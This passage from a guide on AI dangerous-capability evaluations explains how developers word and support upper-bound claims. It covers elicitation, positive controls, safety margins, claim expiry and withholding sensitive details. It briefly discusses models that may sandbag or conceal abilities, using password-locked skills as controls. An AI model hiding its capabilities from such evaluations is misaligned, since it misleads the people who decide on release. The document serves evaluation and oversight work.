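STREAM also asks developers to say what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this interpretation beforehand. For an upper bound, registering it means publishing $U$ or giving it to a credible outsider before testing.

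STREAM covers much of the template, but its elicitation criterion does not specifically mention learning rates, failed training runs or positive controls. A developer could describe its dataset and prompts in full and still leave readers unable to tell whether the training was underpowered. STREAM applies only to the reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues say that a report on a badly flawed evaluation can meet the standard if it lets readers see the flaws.

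The official guidance from 2026 is less specific about upper bounds. In July, NAAIMES published a guide for outside evaluators who run automated tests. It covers prompts and inference settings in detail, but interpreting results is outside its scope, so it has no rule for how strongly to word a conclusion. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a US draft with a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary.

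The EU's code of practice matters more to the companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the code's examples of elicitation measures include fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and extra computation. The code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, according to NAAIMES, which is hard without a record of the settings and seeds.

### How three developers' reports compared

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to check the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 23 criteria they counted were not met even partly by any report. Those seven included full details of elicitation and concrete conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusion, two of the most important entries for an upper bound.

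The amount of detail varied even within one report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA but 8 of 22 for its long biology questions. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, but OpenAI's report omitted it. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models, so readers could have mistaken a limit of the test for a plateau in the models' ability.

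This assessment is a starting point, not an audit of compliance, because all three reports came out before STREAM did. All three assessors had helped write the standard. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment, but only one of them made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published more than most, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was in early 2025. They also don't show what developers publish now.

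### Matching the wording to the evidence

A conclusion should be no stronger than the weakest part of the evidence. Repeating a run with ten seeds does not make up for a missing control, because all ten runs may share the same fault.

| Wording | What earns it |
|---|---|
| "We did not observe it" | A test whose conditions and number of attempts the report describes |
| "This search did not find it" | A full log of prompts, settings and runs; best settings inside the range tried; repaired spurious failures; held-out scores with intervals |
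| "It is unlikely within this budget" | All of the above, plus a control that the recipe passes repeatedly, several seeds, little gain from a longer run, and a stated assumption about concealment |
| "It is bounded for these users until a stated date" | All of the above, plus a margin from comparable past cases that leaves the total below $U$, and a plan for retesting |

"We did not observe it" and "this search did not find it" describe what happened in the test, so if the log is accurate, they stay true even when someone later gets a much higher score. "Unlikely" and "bounded" are predictions that a later score can prove wrong. A developer that relies on a low capability to justify a release needs one of these predictions, because attackers can try methods the developer didn't test.

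The claim in a report's summary is often stronger than the one in its body. "We did not observe successful attacks" becomes "the model cannot carry out attacks", although nobody has done any more work. The summary should repeat the wording that the evidence supports, along with the users and the date.

### An invented report, before and after

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer plans to release a model through a service that lets customers fine-tune it on demonstrations but not with RL. Before testing, the developer decides that the release would be too dangerous if a customer could get the model to solve 60% of a set of tasks on breaking into industrial control systems. The developer assumes that a determined customer could pay for a large training run.

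With the best prompt, the model solves 31% of the tasks. Three training runs at a single learning rate score 33%, 34% and 36% on 400 held-out tasks, and the score is still rising at the last checkpoint. The evaluators run no positive control, and they conclude in their draft that the model can solve "at most 36%" of the tasks.

The evidence doesn't support the draft's claim that 36% is an upper bound. The model has reached 36%, so that figure is a lower bound. With 400 tasks, the 95% interval is about 31% to 41%, so even this trained model might average more than 36% on new tasks. A longer run would probably raise the score. The evaluators can't tell whether a different learning rate would have worked better, and three seeds could easily miss a skill that appears in only some runs. They also don't know whether their recipe can bring out a skill the model is known to have.

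The draft has earned only this:

> Our best result was 36% (95% interval 31–41%), from the best of three training runs, so we did not observe a score of 60%. The score was still rising when training stopped, and we ran no positive control.

The evaluators then try learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$. Scores peak at five times the original rate and are lower on both sides. At that rate and twice the original training length, ten runs with different seeds score between 38% and 45% on the development tasks, averaging 41%. Three runs at four times the original length average 1 point more, with a 95% interval for the difference from about −2 to 4 points.

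For the control, they password-lock a known programming skill in a copy of the model, and the recipe recovers more than 90% of it in all five runs. They read the failed attempts and find no refusals or formatting errors. They then retest the three best of the ten models on 400 new tasks. The highest score is 43%, with an interval of 38% to 48%.

The model can therefore do better than the "at most 36%" in the first draft. To see whether it might reach 60%, the evaluators consider a customer who can pay for runs four times as long as the ten, which is two more doublings. Taking the upper ends of both intervals gives

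$$48+2\times4=56\%.$$

This is below the ceiling, and it is fairly cautious, because both estimates would have to be too low by a wide margin at once. The evaluators can now write:

> A customer of the fine-tuning service is unlikely to reach 60% with prompts or supervised training runs up to four times as long as ours. Our best trained model scored 43% (95% interval 38–48%), and our training recipe recovered a hidden programming skill in all five runs. We did not test RL, which the service does not offer, or demonstrations better than ours. We assume the model was not concealing this ability in a way our training would fail to remove.

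The rewritten conclusion is longer because it includes what could make it wrong. A customer with better demonstrations might still exceed 60%, and a reader who knows of such a customer can now see that the claim does not cover them. The evaluators can't yet say how long the bound will hold, because their work doesn't show how much improved methods might raise the score over the next few months.

### Setting the safety margin

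The best available evidence for a margin is how far past estimates fell short. For each earlier model $j$, the evaluator takes the best score from before release, $B_j$, and the best score that anyone has since reached with the same model on the same test, $L_j$. The gain is

$$g_j=L_j-B_j.$$

If the new model is comparable with $n$ earlier ones, its gain is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$. The chance that it will be larger than every past gain is therefore at most

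$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

If an evaluator sets the margin at the largest past gain, the risk that the bound is too low is up to 25% with three earlier models, up to 10% with nine, and up to 5% with nineteen.

Suppose the invented developer tested nine earlier models equally thoroughly and followed them for six months, during which they gained 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7 and 9 points. The margin is 9 points, and $48+9=57\%$ is below the ceiling. The evaluators should not add the 8 points for longer training, because the past gains already include what people achieved with bigger budgets. They could then write that the capability "is bounded below 60% for customers of this service" until a date six months after the test, with a risk of roughly one in ten that better methods will exceed the bound. Whoever approves the release has to decide whether that risk is low enough.

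The past cases have to resemble the new one. Including GPT-4 Turbo's jump with a better scaffold would make almost any ceiling indefensible. Evaluators can reasonably leave it out if the first test of that model was much cruder than the new test, but they should write down their rule for choosing cases before they look at the gains. Otherwise they will be tempted to drop the cases that undermine the bound.

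Gains also depend on a model's starting score. A rise from 5% to 15% and a rise from 85% to 95% are both 10 points, and both multiply the odds of success by about 3.4. For a model that starts at 50%, adding 10 points gives 60%, but multiplying the odds by 3.4 gives 77%. It is safest to use past models that started near the new model's score. If there are too few, the evaluator can calculate the margin both in points and as a multiple of the odds, then use the larger result.

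Past gains are probably smaller, on average, than the models could have achieved. The later score is also only the best anyone has found, and few people keep working with an old model after a better one appears. But a later score can be too high if someone trained the model on the test items.

Under STREAM, a developer has to give a forecast instead of a margin. The forecast covers how much the model's performance might rise with better elicitation over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if the developer will publish the weights. In their sample text, McCaslin and colleagues forecast a 1.3-fold improvement within three to four months, but they made up the figure to show the format, so using it as a default margin would be a mistake.

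Sometimes no number is defensible. The evaluator may have only two or three earlier models to compare, or the test may be of a new kind on which no earlier model has a later score. If the score is still rising or the control has failed, the new search is not comparable with the thorough searches behind the past gains. Gains on models that concealed nothing are a poor guide to a model that may be sandbagging. If the weights will be public, the claim would have to hold for years, but the past cases may cover only a few months.

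If no cases support a margin, the report should say that it has no defensible margin and claim nothing stronger than "unlikely within this budget". A round figure such as 10 points, chosen without such cases, mainly reflects how cautious the report's writers felt.

### When the claim expires

The claim should last no longer than the period over which the evaluators followed the earlier models, so six months of follow-up can't support a two-year claim. If no one has run a new test by the expiry date, the claim lapses and the wording goes back to "unlikely within this budget" at the time of the original test.

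Some events should end the claim sooner:

- The developer changes the model, adds tools or raises the limits on computation.
- Customers gain a new kind of access, such as RL in the invented example, or the weights leak.
- A new method raises a similar model's score by more than the margin.
- Training becomes cheap enough for the users to exceed the budget in the claim.
- Someone finds a fault in the grader or the test items that could have lowered the score.

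METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the EU's code, includes a section on updating model reports. A list of triggers for an update only works if a team is assigned to watch for them. The report should name that team, and the evaluators should keep the trained weights and the test software so that they can try a new method within days.

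### Withholding details and still allowing a check

Some of the information readers need would also help an attacker. Expert demonstrations of a dangerous task are instructions for doing it. A prompt that gets past a safeguard will work for anyone who copies it, and an attacker can learn which step to repair from a precise account of where the model gets stuck. Developers may also want to keep a good elicitation method from competitors.

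*Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, divides the details of AI biology tests into three groups. Task examples, broad findings and the study's limitations can usually be public. In-depth methods, full threat models and broad descriptions of how the evaluators enhanced the model go to trusted networks. Training data and specific vulnerabilities stay private. A detail's group may change with the result, since a description that is harmless for a weak model may be dangerous for a strong one.

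If a developer followed these tiers without outside review, the public would see the conclusion but little of the evidence that the search was strong. STREAM partly addresses this by letting a developer leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that party's statement about them.

The reviewers' statement has to be specific, because "We reviewed the company's methods" could describe an hour's conversation. A useful statement would list the logs and settings the reviewers saw, what they asked for and did not get, how long they had, and which entries of the template they confirmed. Much of the template can stay public anyway, since the number of seeds, the range of learning rates, the budget, the intervals and the control's success rate would seldom help anyone build a weapon.

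Reviewers can also test the recipe without publishing it. They could hide a skill of their choice in a copy of the model and ask the developer's team to recover it using the recipe. If the team succeeds without knowing how the skill was hidden, the reviewers can vouch for the recipe and keep its details secret. The reviewers can also repeat a few runs picked at random from the log, which would make it harder to leave out seeds that gave inconvenient results.

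If the ceiling is secret, the developer can instead publish a cryptographic hash of its plan before testing. The hash is a short string calculated from the file, so reviewers who see the plan later can recalculate it and confirm that nobody has changed the ceiling. The file should include a long random number, because otherwise an outsider could try every likely ceiling until one produced the same hash.

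The reviewers' right to publish also matters, because a developer that controls the only published account can leave out their reservations. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't train towards particular tasks. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own assessment beside the company's and corrects it later if it finds errors or changes its mind. Readers of a separate account can see whether the reviewers accepted "unlikely" or would say only "this search did not find it".
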